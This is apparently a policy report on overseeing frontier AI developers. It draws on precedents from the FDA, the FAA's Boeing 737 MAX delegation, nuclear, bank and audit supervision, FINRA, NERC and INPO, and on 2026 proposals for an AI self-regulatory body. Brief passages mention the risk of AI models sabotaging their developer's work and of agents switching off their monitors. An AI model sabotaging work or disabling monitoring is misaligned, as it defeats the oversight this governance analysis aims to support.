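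The law was the other obstacle. The FDA had to run the pilot through De Novo classification, an existing route for new kinds of low- and moderate-risk devices, and few of the participants' products qualified. If it had approved a product on special pilot terms, those terms would also have applied to similar devices from companies outside the pilot. The agency also could not make participants provide more information than existing law required. It decided that it needed new legislation to continue. At least one expert had warned it of this early on, according to RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report*.

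The pilot is weak evidence for or against trusting well-run developers. The FDA assumed that good processes result in safe software, but the pilot had too few volunteers (nine) and eligible products to test this. An AI regulator that wants to try the same approach should settle its criteria first and get the legal power to demand data.

In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA a narrower power, to approve a device maker's plan for future changes to a product, including how the company will test them. Once the plan is approved, the company can make those changes without a new application. This suits AI-enabled devices that their makers expect to retrain. The approval covers specific changes to one product, so the FDA does not have to trust the company in general.

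### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FDA never came to rely on a software company's own judgement. The FAA had relied on aircraft manufacturers' judgement for decades when two crashes of a new Boeing model killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019.

Under a programme the FAA set up in 2005, an approved manufacturer's employees can check on the FAA's behalf that a design meets the agency's rules, while staying on the company's payroll. By 2016 the FAA had delegated 87 percent of the certification work on the 737 MAX to Boeing, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. The delegated work included plans that covered the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), new software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots.

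Boeing added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines, mounted in a different position, affected its stability in some conditions. The software used only one of the two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On both flights that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down until the pilots lost control.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, is the fullest account of what the FAA did not know. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Four Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of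 them told the agency.

In 2013 Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function might lead to more certification work and pilot training. A Boeing employee acting for the FAA agreed. In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speeds, and hours later Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed to the removal did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash.

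Not all of this silence broke FAA rules. But in a 2016 Boeing survey of its employees who acted for the FAA, 39 percent of respondents perceived "undue pressure" and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

The FAA had reason to be wary of Boeing well before the crashes. By 2015 it had 13 enforcement investigations open against the company, many of them about known problems that Boeing had failed to fix. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the investigations had found employees representing Boeing's interests when they were supposed to represent the FAA's. The FAA settled all 13 investigations for $12 million, with up to $24 million more due if Boeing broke the agreement, and Boeing kept its delegated powers.

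Investigators disagreed about how much delegation itself was to blame. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, points out that most aviation authorities delegate work, which gives them access to expertise they lack. It argues that even extensive delegation does not compromise safety if the regulator stays closely involved. The FAA had not stayed closely involved. Its office for overseeing Boeing had too few specialists and knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's plans for certifying the system.

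The Department of Transportation's inspector general found in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. The FAA still did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The inspector general also found that the delegation system did not make Boeing's employees independent enough.

How the FAA handled updates is especially relevant to AI. It certified the MAX as a variant of a 1967 design, so Boeing had to show compliance only for the parts it changed and the areas those changes affected. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that this approach worked for separate changes but missed their cumulative effects. The House committee's staff thought that certifying the MAX as a new aircraft might have exposed the danger. A special committee appointed by the transportation secretary disagreed in January 2020, concluding that certifying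 it as new would not have made it safer. The FAA's *737 MAX Timeline* (2022) records that the agency published a plan in May 2020 to address the issues the special committee had raised.

### What changed after the crashes

The FAA grounded the MAX in March 2019 and let it fly again in November 2020, after changes to its design, crew procedures and pilot training. The Senate Commerce Committee found that, during the retesting, Boeing had "inappropriately influenced" FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

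In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The act requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS. The FAA must approve each company employee who acts on its behalf, and managers who interfere with these employees face penalties. Before delegating the approval of a critical new feature, the FAA must check the company's assumptions about how pilots will respond. The act also led to a rule requiring manufacturers to have safety management systems.

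The FAA now also uses technical advisory boards. According to a library guide from Union College, these boards look for new features whose failure could be catastrophic and check whether the right FAA offices took part. The FAA used one when it recertified the MAX and set up another for the Boeing 777X.

Reform of the rule on changes to existing aircraft has been slower. The Department of Transportation OIG made 14 recommendations in 2021, and its online record still lists two as open, including one to update that rule to deal with new technology in old designs.

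### Forty updates a year

If an AI developer made 40 material updates to its models in a year and a full review of each took 60 days, one review team would need more than six and a half years to review them all. Seven teams working in parallel could keep up with this one developer, but each update would still be delayed by two months, and by then the developer would have made six or seven more.

The regulator could instead approve the developer's testing process, let it release updates that pass, and fully retest 8 of the 40 at random. Suppose 2 of the 40 have a serious defect that the developer missed, such as a new way around the safeguards against cyberattacks. The first defective update has a 32/40 chance of being outside the sample, and if it is, the second has a 31/39 chance of being outside too. The chance of sampling at least one of them is therefore 1 − (32/40)(31/39), or about 36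 percent.

Doubling the sample to 16 raises the chance to 65 percent, and reaching 95 percent would take 31 updates. Choosing the riskiest updates can help much more. Suppose the regulator can pick out ten that look risky, perhaps because they involve extensive retraining or give the model new tools. The results depend on where the two defects really are:

| Updates the regulator retests | Both defects among the risky 10 | One among the risky 10, one elsewhere | Both among the other 30 |
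|---|---|---|---|
| 8 at random from all 40 | 36% | 36% | 36% |
| 16 at random from all 40 | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| 8 from the risky 10 | 98% | 80% | 0% |
| 6 from the risky 10, 2 from the other 30 | 87% | 63% | 13% |

Testing only the risky group works very well if the regulator has identified it correctly, but misses both defects if they are elsewhere. The developer would also have an incentive to describe a risky update as routine, as Boeing did with MCAS. A few random tests make such mislabeling riskier for the developer. The regulator should choose which updates to retest only after the developer has cleared them, so that the developer cannot take extra care with the ones it knows will be retested.

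These figures hold only if a full review always finds the defect. If it finds only four in five defects, the chance that eight random tests catch at least one falls from 36 to about 30 percent. Eight reviews would also take 480 days of work, so the regulator would need two teams.

Random testing is better at exposing a weak testing process than at stopping a particular bad update. If the developer missed two defects every year, random testing would have a 74 percent chance of catching at least one within three years, but any defects it didn't catch would be in use. This may be tolerable for defects that the developer can fix after release, but not for one that could help someone make a biological weapon.

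If a regulator finds a defect in an update, it should review the developer's approval, because the defect is evidence about every update that the same process cleared. Suppose the regulator thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the process is good, meaning that one in 100 of the updates it clears is defective, and a 10 percent chance that it is poor, meaning that one in ten is. A sample of eight updates would include at least one defective update about 8 percent of the time if the process is good and 57 percent of the time if it is poor. Finding a defect should therefore raise the regulator's estimate that the process is poor from 10 to about 45 percent, while a clean sample should lower it only to about 5 percent.

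Fixing the defective update would not resolve that larger doubt. The regulator should find out why the developer's tests missed the defect and retest other updates that relied on those tests. It should be more lenient if the developer finds a defect and reports it promptly, since otherwise developers would have a reason not to report defects.

### Dividing the work

The US categories for changes to medicines could be adapted to AI. European aviation has a similar arrangement, in which an approved design company can classify its own changes as major or minor and approve the minor ones itself. An AI law could divide updates like this:

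| Kind of change | Who clears it |
|---|---|
| A new frontier model; a large gain in a dangerous capability; weaker safeguards; first access to sensitive systems, such as the developer's own training systems | The regulator tests the system before release or internal use |
| Further training with no large gain in a dangerous capability; new tools; combining two models | The developer tests it and notifies the regulator, which has a short time to object |
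| Small bug fixes; changes to the interface; stricter filters | The developer clears it and keeps a record, and the regulator retests a sample |

Urgent security fixes need an exception, because a delay could put users at greater risk. The developer could release the fix immediately and send the regulator the test results afterwards. Drug companies can already strengthen a safety warning on a label before the FDA approves the new wording.

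Ball and Ramakrishnan would object that nobody knows which technical changes matter for safety. That is a good reason to sort updates by what the changed system can do and what it has access to, not by how the developer changed it. Developers would have to run a short set of capability tests to classify each update, and doubtful cases would go in the stricter category. A regulator could still miss a danger that no test covers, as with NDMA in valsartan, so it would also need reports of problems after release.

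Each new version of a model should be compared with the last version the regulator fully tested. Suppose the law requires a product test when a model's score on a cyberattack test rises by five points. If each version were compared only with the one before it, a developer could make ten updates that each add two points, for a total of 20, without triggering the product test. Comparing each version with the last fully tested one would trigger it at the third update. The law could also require a full test at least once a year, in case small changes have interacted in ways that the score does not show.

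The regulator's own testers should concentrate on the top category. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine US auditing systems, including those for aircraft and medical software, and found that public bodies do more of the work where the potential harm to outsiders is great, the risks are uncertain and the information is sensitive. The paper recommends that governments take a direct part in safety-critical tests of AI models, which could require hundreds of staff in a large jurisdiction. It did not measure which auditing arrangement works best.

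A developer should lose the right to clear its own updates if it hides a relevant test result, changes a model after testing without telling the regulator, pressures its testers, or repeatedly fails to fix known problems. The last condition would have applied to Boeing in 2015. A single missed defect could suspend this right only for similar updates, until the developer corrects its tests.

This sanction is more credible than closing the company, because customers could keep using the models they already have. It would still hurt the developer, since one used to releasing 40 updates a year would get about six through a single review team. The regulator could then return the privilege in stages, as the FAA has done with Boeing. In 2019 the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for finished MAX aircraft. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue them again in alternate weeks,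 with FAA inspectors issuing them in the other weeks.

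## Checking compliance through inspection, supervision and audit

If a developer clears most of its own updates, someone has to check how it does so. The United States has long checked companies in three ways. Government inspectors work at every nuclear power plant, examiners question banks' managers, and accounting firms audit listed companies while a separate board inspects the accountants. Since 2025 the government has scaled back all three.

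| | Nuclear inspectors | Bank examiners | Financial auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The whole plant, its records and its staff | Internal reports, systems and staff | Accounts and the records behind them |
| Frequency | Daily | Every 12 to 18 months, or continuously at the largest banks | Yearly |
| Who pays | Plant operators, through fees to the regulator | Mostly banks, through fees and insurance premiums | The audited company |
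| Who sees the result | The public, except for security details | The bank and its supervisors | The public sees the auditor's opinion |

### Inspectors at nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed resident inspectors at power plants since 1978, with at least two at each plant. They visit the control room, read the operators' log, watch tests and repairs, and ask employees about safety concerns, according to an NRC background paper. NRC rules entitle them to "unfettered access". Inspectors can spend no more than seven years at one plant, and the agency discourages them from socialising with plant staff.

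The NRC rates most faults by how much they raised the risk of an accident. Suppose a bad repair leaves an emergency generator unable to start for three weeks, and that losing the generator raises the yearly chance of reactor core damage by one in 10,000. Three weeks is 3/52 of a year, so the fault added 3/52 × 1/10,000, or about six in a million, to the risk. An increase below one in a million is rated Green, and the next bands are White (up to ten in a million), Yellow (up to 100 in a million) and Red. The fault is therefore White, which means "low-to-moderate" significance according to Power Magazine.

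These colours determine how closely the NRC watches the plant. Its manual of May 2026 (NRC) has five main levels:

| Level | What puts a plant there | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only Green findings, or White ones the operator found itself | Normal inspections |
| 2 | Any other White findings | Inspectors review the operator's analysis of the causes |
| 3 | One Yellow finding | Inspectors also check for themselves how far the problem extends |
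| 4 | One Red or several Yellow findings | A much wider inspection, an outside review of safety culture and a meeting with the NRC's commissioners |
| 5 | The NRC no longer trusts the operator to run the plant safely | The NRC orders a shutdown |

A plant at level 4 stays there until inspectors confirm that the operator has kept its written commitments, even if every original finding is closed. The public can see each plant's level, so local residents and investors can put pressure on the operator too.

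In March 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) voted for changes to its inspections. Together with earlier changes and planned cuts to security inspections, they reduce routine inspection hours by 38 percent. The NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* justifies this by citing 25 years of improving performance and inspections that rarely found anything. In April the NRC voted to roughly halve the resources for security inspections (NRC). Inspectors will check cybersecurity every three years instead of every two, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). The NRC now supplies the mock attackers who test a plant's guards, but it eventually plans to observe exercises run by the operator instead.

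New screening thresholds also let lower-risk faults leave the rating process sooner (Morgan Lewis, *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process*, 2026). In September, a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) questioned whether the NRC had adequately assessed the combined effect of its many reforms on safety.

An AI regulator could copy the fixed steps but not the risk calculation, which has no equivalent for AI. It could instead grade a fault by which safeguard failed, how long the failure lasted and whether another safeguard caught it. The NRC treats White faults leniently when operators find them themselves, and this would suit AI too. The NRC no longer moves plants to level 3 for several White faults, but an AI regulator should count minor faults together, because it can't be sure that any of them is minor.

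### Bank examiners and their ratings

US examiners score a bank from 1 (best) to 5 on its capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, then give it an overall score (Duane Morris (2026)). A poor score can block a merger and raise the bank's deposit insurance premiums. The bank is not allowed to publish its score.

The Federal Reserve assigns a dedicated team of examiners to each of the largest banks. In 2014, each of the eight biggest banking groups had a team of 15 to 20 people, according to *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach et al., 2015). Each team spent most of its time reading the bank's internal reports, some of them daily, and regularly met the bank's managers to ask how they had reached their decisions.

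An examiner who finds a weakness can issue a "matter requiring attention", a formal demand that the bank fix it. Since 2 November 2026, a rule from two of the three main federal bank regulators has allowed this only if the bank has broken a law, or if an imprudent practice has materially harmed its finances or could reasonably be expected to do so. Examiners can still raise lesser weaknesses as "supervisory observations", but the bank decides whether to act on them (OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026)). The Federal Reserve has adopted similar standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine Unsafe or Unsound Practices* (2026).

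Regulators also want the scores to depend more on material financial risk and less on policies and paperwork. Their proposal would stop giving management special weight in the overall score (Orrick's *FFIEC proposes revisions to interagency bank rating system* (2026)). Some commenters called the change overdue. Others objected that financial harm shows up only after problems have developed, so examiners would lose the chance to act on early signs, according to Morgan Lewis' *Banking Agencies Propose Major Changes to How Financial Institutions Are Rated* (2026).

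The Federal Reserve has already relaxed its separate ratings for large banks. Campbell (2026) reports in *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system* that about 80 percent of banks with more than $100 billion in assets now count as well managed, a sharp increase from 2024. Because the criteria changed, the increase does not show that the banks are better run. The Federal Reserve also announced in 2025 that it would cut supervision staff at its Washington headquarters by about 30 percent, and it is now reorganising supervision into five regions, each under one leader, according to Berry.

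Bank examiners can at least estimate financial harm. An AI supervisor that had to show financial harm before acting could do very little, because a badly guarded copy of a model's weights causes the developer no financial loss until someone steals it.

### Auditors who are inspected themselves

A company listed on a US stock exchange must have its accounts audited every year, and it chooses and pays the auditor. After the Enron scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect the auditors. The board inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and most others at least once every three years. Audit firms do not choose or pay their inspectors, and fees on listed companies and stockbrokers fund the board.

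PCAOB inspectors pick a sample of a firm's audits, partly by risk and partly at random, and check whether the evidence supported the auditor's opinion. The evidence was inadequate in 46 percent of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39 percent in 2024. The rates for all audits are probably lower, because inspectors look for risky ones. The board publishes these faults without naming the clients. It publishes its criticisms of a firm's quality controls only if the firm fails to fix the problems within a year.

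These inspections depend on firms not knowing in advance which audits will be inspected. Between 2015 and 2017, senior staff at KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect and reworked some of the files. The firm had hired a former PCAOB employee who supplied some of the information. KPMG paid $50 million in 2019 to settle charges over this and other misconduct.

In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB and give its work to the Securities and Exchange Commission, but Senate rules kept the provision out of the final law. The board postponed a new standard for audit firms' quality controls by a year, to December 2026. The Commission, which oversees the board, has since replaced most of the board's members and cut the board's 2026 budget by about 9 percent.

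AI has so few developers that a similar board could repeat part of every developer's audit each year. It would not need to choose a sample of audits, which someone could leak.

### Whether checking changes behaviour

The best evidence on auditors comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), which reports an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Each plant normally hired and paid its own pollution auditor. For about half the plants, chosen at random, the researchers changed the system for two years. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent engineers to repeat some of the auditors' measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

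Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, while the true figure was 59 percent according to independent measurements. Auditors in the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. The plants they audited also cut their pollution, mostly because the worst polluters improved. The experiment tested the changes together, so it cannot show how much random assignment would achieve without the repeat measurements.

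The lesson about incentives probably applies to AI auditors, who may also want to be rehired. Repeating measurements could even be easier for AI than for smoke, which changes from day to day, because a second team can run the same test on a saved copy of the same model. But a second team can't rerun a test to check an auditor's judgement of whether a safety committee is independent.

*Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) examined inspections by California's workplace safety agency, which chose some firms in dangerous industries at random between 1996 and 2006. The study compared 409 inspected firms with 409 similar firms that the agency could have chosen but did not. Inspected firms had 9.4 percent fewer injuries and 26 percent lower injury costs. The study found no sign that inspections reduced jobs, sales or the firms' chances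 of survival.

This is good evidence that inspections can prevent familiar accidents, such as falls. It is weaker evidence for AI, where inspectors don't yet know which precautions matter most. They could still look for known faults, such as an agent with permissions it does not need, and track whether these become rarer.

Banks are closer to AI developers in size and complexity, but no one has randomly assigned supervisors to them. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, instead compared similar banks across the Federal Reserve's 12 districts. Supervisors spend more time on the largest banks in their own district, so one of the largest banks in its district gets more attention than a similar bank in a district with bigger ones. The closely watched banks held less risky loans, had steadier earnings and suffered less in downturns, but they did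 not grow more slowly or earn less.

The study matched banks on size and other characteristics, but being a leading local bank might itself make managers more cautious. It also compared banks under more supervision with banks under less, so it cannot show what happens when supervision begins. It still counters a common objection to supervising AI developers, that close supervision must slow a company down.

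### Nine auditing systems compared

Stein and colleagues compared who does the checking in nine systems from critical sectors with rapid innovation, including company accounts and cybersecurity at nuclear plants. For each system, they recorded whether public or private bodies wrote the tests, collected the evidence and judged it. They then used rough proxies to rate the conditions that might explain the differences. For example, they measured uncertainty about risk by the length of the relevant international standards and the share still in draft.

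Public bodies did more of the checking where risks were severe or uncertain, information was sensitive, claims were expensive to verify and a few companies dominated the market. On a scale from 1 to 3 that averages all the conditions, nuclear cybersecurity scored 2.66, aircraft 2.43 and company accounts 1.43. AI scored anywhere from 1.7 to 2.86, depending on assumptions about its risks and market, so the method does not settle the main disagreement about AI. The low end would put AI near financial products, where private auditors do most of the checking, while the high end is above the scores of all nine systems.

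Stein and colleagues recommend a direct government role for AI, which would include tests that need access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors, overseen by a public body, could check a company's management and most of its security, and run standard tests that need only ordinary access.

Stein and colleagues' staffing estimates are less certain. They scaled the number of public auditors in each sector to the revenue of the US generative AI industry, which they put at $25 billion in 2024. This gave estimates of 100 to 200 staff based on medical devices, 600 to 900 based on aviation, and 1,250 to 2,000 based on nuclear cybersecurity. They call these rough approximations, and revenue is a poor guide to how many tests a model needs. Staffing can also be estimated from the number of companies. If the regulator assigned a team of 15 to 20 to each of six developers, as was done for the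 biggest banks in 2014, it would need 90 to 120 people, plus shared specialists in biology or cyberattacks.

### Continuous supervision or an annual audit

Wills and others who favour supervision want a permanent team of officials assigned to each leading AI developer, an arrangement sometimes called dedicated continuous supervision. Wills would let the team delay a model's deployment or order changes. Most of the evidence is digital, so the officials would not have to be in the developer's offices every day, but they might examine the model's weights there so that no copy left the building.

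Google prefers an annual audit by an established professional firm, at least until there are agreed technical standards. The auditor would check whether the developer had followed its own safety framework, using a predefined set of documents such as model cards (the summaries developers publish with their models). The developer could respond to the findings and plan corrections before the auditor finished the report, which would go confidentially to an industry-funded regulator. Before releasing a materially new model, the developer would also have to attest that it had followed its framework. Later, auditors could also test the models.

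| | Annual audit of predefined documents | Continuous supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | Whether the company followed its approval procedure | Which agents are running now, what they can do and what their logs show |
| Security | Policies, access lists and earlier test results | Current alerts, staff interviews and surprise attempts to steal the weights |
| Safety testing | Model cards and final test reports | Raw results, abandoned tests and repeat runs |

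An annual audit costs less and exposes fewer secrets, and a company knows what the auditor will ask for. It would work well for things that change slowly, such as whether the safety committee meets or whether staff can report concerns anonymously. Defining in advance which documents the auditor will ask for also makes it easier to compare companies.

A yearly audit of predefined documents is poorly suited to internal deployment, where a company can change an agent's permissions in minutes. If an agent had a dangerous permission for 30 days, an auditor who checked the system on one random day of the year would have only an 8 percent chance of seeing it. The auditor could find it later in the logs, but only if the logs were among the predefined documents, and the agent might already have caused harm. The company would also know from the agreed list which records the auditor would not check.

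Supervisors can follow up on unexpected evidence. They can also ask every developer the same question, such as how it stops agents from switching off their monitors, and see which answer is weakest, a comparison that an auditor with one client cannot make. However, supervisors depend heavily on what the company chooses to show them, and they may come to share its outlook. Wills suggests assigning supervisors to a different company at least every five years and making them wait several years before working for a company they supervised.

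A law could use annual audits to check management procedures and a small permanent team to oversee internal deployment, security and dangerous capabilities. This is affordable with only six leading US developers. If the number grew to 50, the regulator would probably have to keep permanent teams for the riskiest developers and rely on audits for the rest.

### Finding, clearing and paying the auditors

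Few people know enough about frontier models to challenge the engineers who build them, and developers can pay these experts far more than a government can. A regulator could train accountants and security specialists to check procedures, leaving its few AI experts free to test models. Stein and colleagues estimate that testing for a single threat might take up to a dozen people, so even a large audit firm could struggle to serve several developers at once.

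Security clearances would further reduce the supply of auditors. Stein and colleagues would require them for auditors who examine the inner workings of highly capable models. An auditor without a clearance could not check how a model performed on the US government's classified cyberattack benchmarks. Clearances can take months, and many AI researchers in the United States are foreign citizens, who generally cannot get them. A regulator could set up a small cleared team for the most sensitive tests and let other auditors work without clearances.

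Confidentiality encourages managers to speak freely to bank examiners, but it also prevents outsiders from telling when an examiner has been too lenient. Some commenters on the proposed bank ratings wanted regulators to publish the scores after 90 or 180 days, according to Morgan Lewis. An AI regulator could likewise publish a company's overall grade after a delay and keep security details private, as the NRC does. If companies may fix faults before the final report, as Google proposes, the report should still list the original faults. Otherwise a company could repeat the same mistake every year and always receive a clean report.

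The simplest way to stop developers from choosing lenient auditors is to copy the Gujarat experiment. Developers would pay into a common fund, and the regulator would assign an auditor at random from an approved list, set the fee and have another team repeat some of the work. Random assignment may be impractical if only two or three firms are qualified, but the regulator could still choose the auditor. The regulator should also stop auditors from selling consulting services to the developers they audit. US law already bans many such services in financial auditing and requires the lead partner on each audit to step down after five years.

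### Independent AI auditing so far

Outside experts already test many frontier models, but they seldom examine the company as a whole. METR, a non-profit that studies dangerous capabilities, tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in 2025. OpenAI gave METR access to the model's written reasoning and answered a list of questions about training and testing, but METR could not fully verify the answers. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its report.

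Later that year METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models would sabotage the company's work. METR agreed that the risk was very low but criticised parts of the reasoning. The review was closer to an audit of a company, because the report's argument depended partly on Anthropic's monitoring and security. But Anthropic had invited the review and could have declined to publish it.

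Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, founded a non-profit in 2026 to develop standards for auditing AI companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance. The lowest is a time-limited audit that relies considerably on what the company provides, and the highest is continuous checking designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Brundage and colleagues recommend starting at the lowest level and soon moving the most advanced developers to the second, because the third and fourth need methods that do not yet exist.

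The six developers that promised the White House they would hire auditors by the end of December 2026 will choose those auditors themselves. No public body has set the auditors' qualifications or the minimum access they must have, and none will inspect their work the way the PCAOB inspects accountants' work. California's planned register of AI auditors could help with qualifications, but a firm on the register would still need a developer to grant it access.

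## Choosing who runs the regime

Somebody has to write the detailed rules for AI developers, approve their auditors and act on what the auditors find. A public agency could do this with its own staff. An industry-funded self-regulatory organisation could do it under a government agency's supervision. Or the government could license several private bodies to compete for developers as clients.

| | Public agency | Supervised self-regulatory organisation | Licensed private bodies |
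|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the detailed rules | Officials | The organisation, subject to an agency's approval | Each body, to meet goals the government sets |
| Who pays | Taxpayers, or companies through fees | The industry | Each body's clients |
| Can a company choose its regulator? | No | No | Yes |
| Existing example | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Brokerage firms' regulator (FINRA) | Firms that certify products under EU law |

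Much of the US debate in 2026 has been about the self-regulatory organisation, so it helps to know how the existing ones work.

### FINRA and the Securities and Exchange Commission

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private non-profit body that oversees about 3,200 US brokerage firms. Nearly every firm that trades securities for the public has to belong to it. FINRA writes rules, examines its members and can fine or expel them. Members' fees pay for most of its work. FINRA (2026) reported that its board decides separately each year how to spend the money from fines. This gives staff less reason to punish firms to fund their own work.

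The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government agency for US financial markets, supervises FINRA and must approve most of its rules. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 13-29* explains that the board must authorise a proposal before FINRA files it with the SEC. In June, for example, the board approved the filing of a proposal on remote inspections (FINRA, 2026). The SEC publishes the text, collects comments and normally decides within 45 days, though it can take up to 240. If the SEC misses the final deadline, the rule counts as approved. An approved rule binds every member, including those that opposed it. A member that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

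The government originally meant to do much less. According to an essay for the Cato Institute, William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, wanted the exchanges to lead while the government kept a shotgun "behind the door, loaded, well oiled, cleaned, ready for use". Self-regulation left gaps, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more power to review, change and add to the rules.

### How an electricity standard becomes binding

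In August 2003 a power line in Ohio sagged into overgrown trees, and the failure spread until about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. The industry's standards for running the grid were voluntary. In 2005 Congress allowed a self-regulatory organisation to make them compulsory. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which had run the voluntary system, took on this role under the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC).

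A team of engineers from the industry usually drafts a new standard and revises it after public comments. Power companies, large customers and other groups then vote on it. Each group's vote has a set weight, so the most numerous kind of company cannot decide the result alone. The standard needs two-thirds of the weighted vote to pass. NERC's board then adopts it and sends it to FERC, which can approve it or send it back but cannot rewrite it. After approval, a company that breaks the standard can be fined more than $1 million a day.

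The system can be quick when the government sets a deadline. In April 2013 gunmen damaged 17 transformers at a substation in California. In March 2014 FERC gave NERC 90 days to propose a standard for protecting such sites. NERC met the deadline, and FERC approved the standard that November.

NERC has been much slower to write standards when it had no deadline. A cold spell in February 2011 froze power plants in Texas and nearby states, and staff at FERC and NERC recommended better preparation for winter. NERC issued voluntary guidance instead of a binding standard. In another cold spell in February 2021, more than 4.5 million homes and businesses lost power, and at least 246 people died in Texas. The first compulsory winter standards took effect in April 2023, twelve years after the staff recommendations.

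### The nuclear operators' institute

US nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. All the operators belong to INPO, although it has no legal power over them and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) still regulates every plant.

About every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant for roughly two weeks. The team includes engineers on loan from other operators, who know from their own plants where people take shortcuts. It watches the staff at work, compares what it sees with the industry's best practice and grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. INPO keeps the grades from the public but shares them with the operators' chief executives at a private meeting, where a poor grade is embarrassing. A poor grade also costs the operator money, because the industry's mutual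 insurer, which requires INPO membership, takes the grades into account when it sets premiums.

Nuclear operators have strong reasons to care about safety at each other's plants. Another meltdown could turn the public against all of them. Federal law also makes every operator contribute up to about $166 million per reactor if an accident at any US plant costs more than that plant's insurance covers.

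For years, INPO criticised the management of Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, but this peer pressure had little effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO's president then wrote to the owner's board that the company still had not dealt with the causes, and the company's two top executives soon left. INPO's criticism had more effect once the NRC had shut the plant down.

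US plants have become much more reliable since INPO began. In 1980 a typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year, and by 2000 it usually had none. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, so the improvement can't all be credited to INPO. Neither INPO's teams nor government inspectors recognised the corrosion at Davis-Besse before workers found it in 2002.

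The peer reviews would be harder to copy in the AI industry. In INPO's early years, most nuclear operators had local monopolies and lost nothing by helping each other. AI developers compete for the same customers, and a visiting engineer from a rival could learn valuable secrets. The oil industry had this problem too. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster in 2010, a presidential commission urged oil companies to create an institute like INPO and keep it separate from their main lobbying group, the American Petroleum Institute. The companies set up a safety centre the next year, but they put it inside the lobbying group.

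The insurance link may transfer better to AI. If developers had to pay into a common fund for damage that any of them caused, each would have a financial reason to want the others inspected.

### The 2026 plans for an AI self-regulatory organisation

Thomas proposed a supervised self-regulatory organisation for AI in April 2026, and by July several powerful people wanted something similar. In June, Google proposed its version, a frontier AI regulatory organisation (FARO) that would keep a set of approved tests and check developers' safety and security practices before they release frontier models in the United States. Google argues that such a body could pay market salaries and employ people with security clearances. The Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department could supervise it. Independent directors and industry representatives would share the board, but Google leaves open which group would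 have the majority.

The American Medical Association, which Google lists among its precedents, is a poor example because doctors can choose whether to join it, and state boards decide who may practise medicine. FINRA and NERC are much closer to what Google describes.

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published his own plan on 14 July. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first, then required to sell in the United States once the process had been shown to work. According to a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal (2026), a board of independent technical experts would review the models and the industry would pay. The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX praised the plan.

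The same report said that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. AI companies and Wall Street firms would help set the safety standards. The White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan, but it was unclear how the regulator would be funded or which tests it would require.

Thomas goes into much more detail than any of these. The main parts of the design are:

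- **Board:** Independent members would outnumber industry members by two or three. Developers would elect the industry members together, so that no company had a seat of its own. A new independent member would need majority support from both the industry members and the sitting independent ones.
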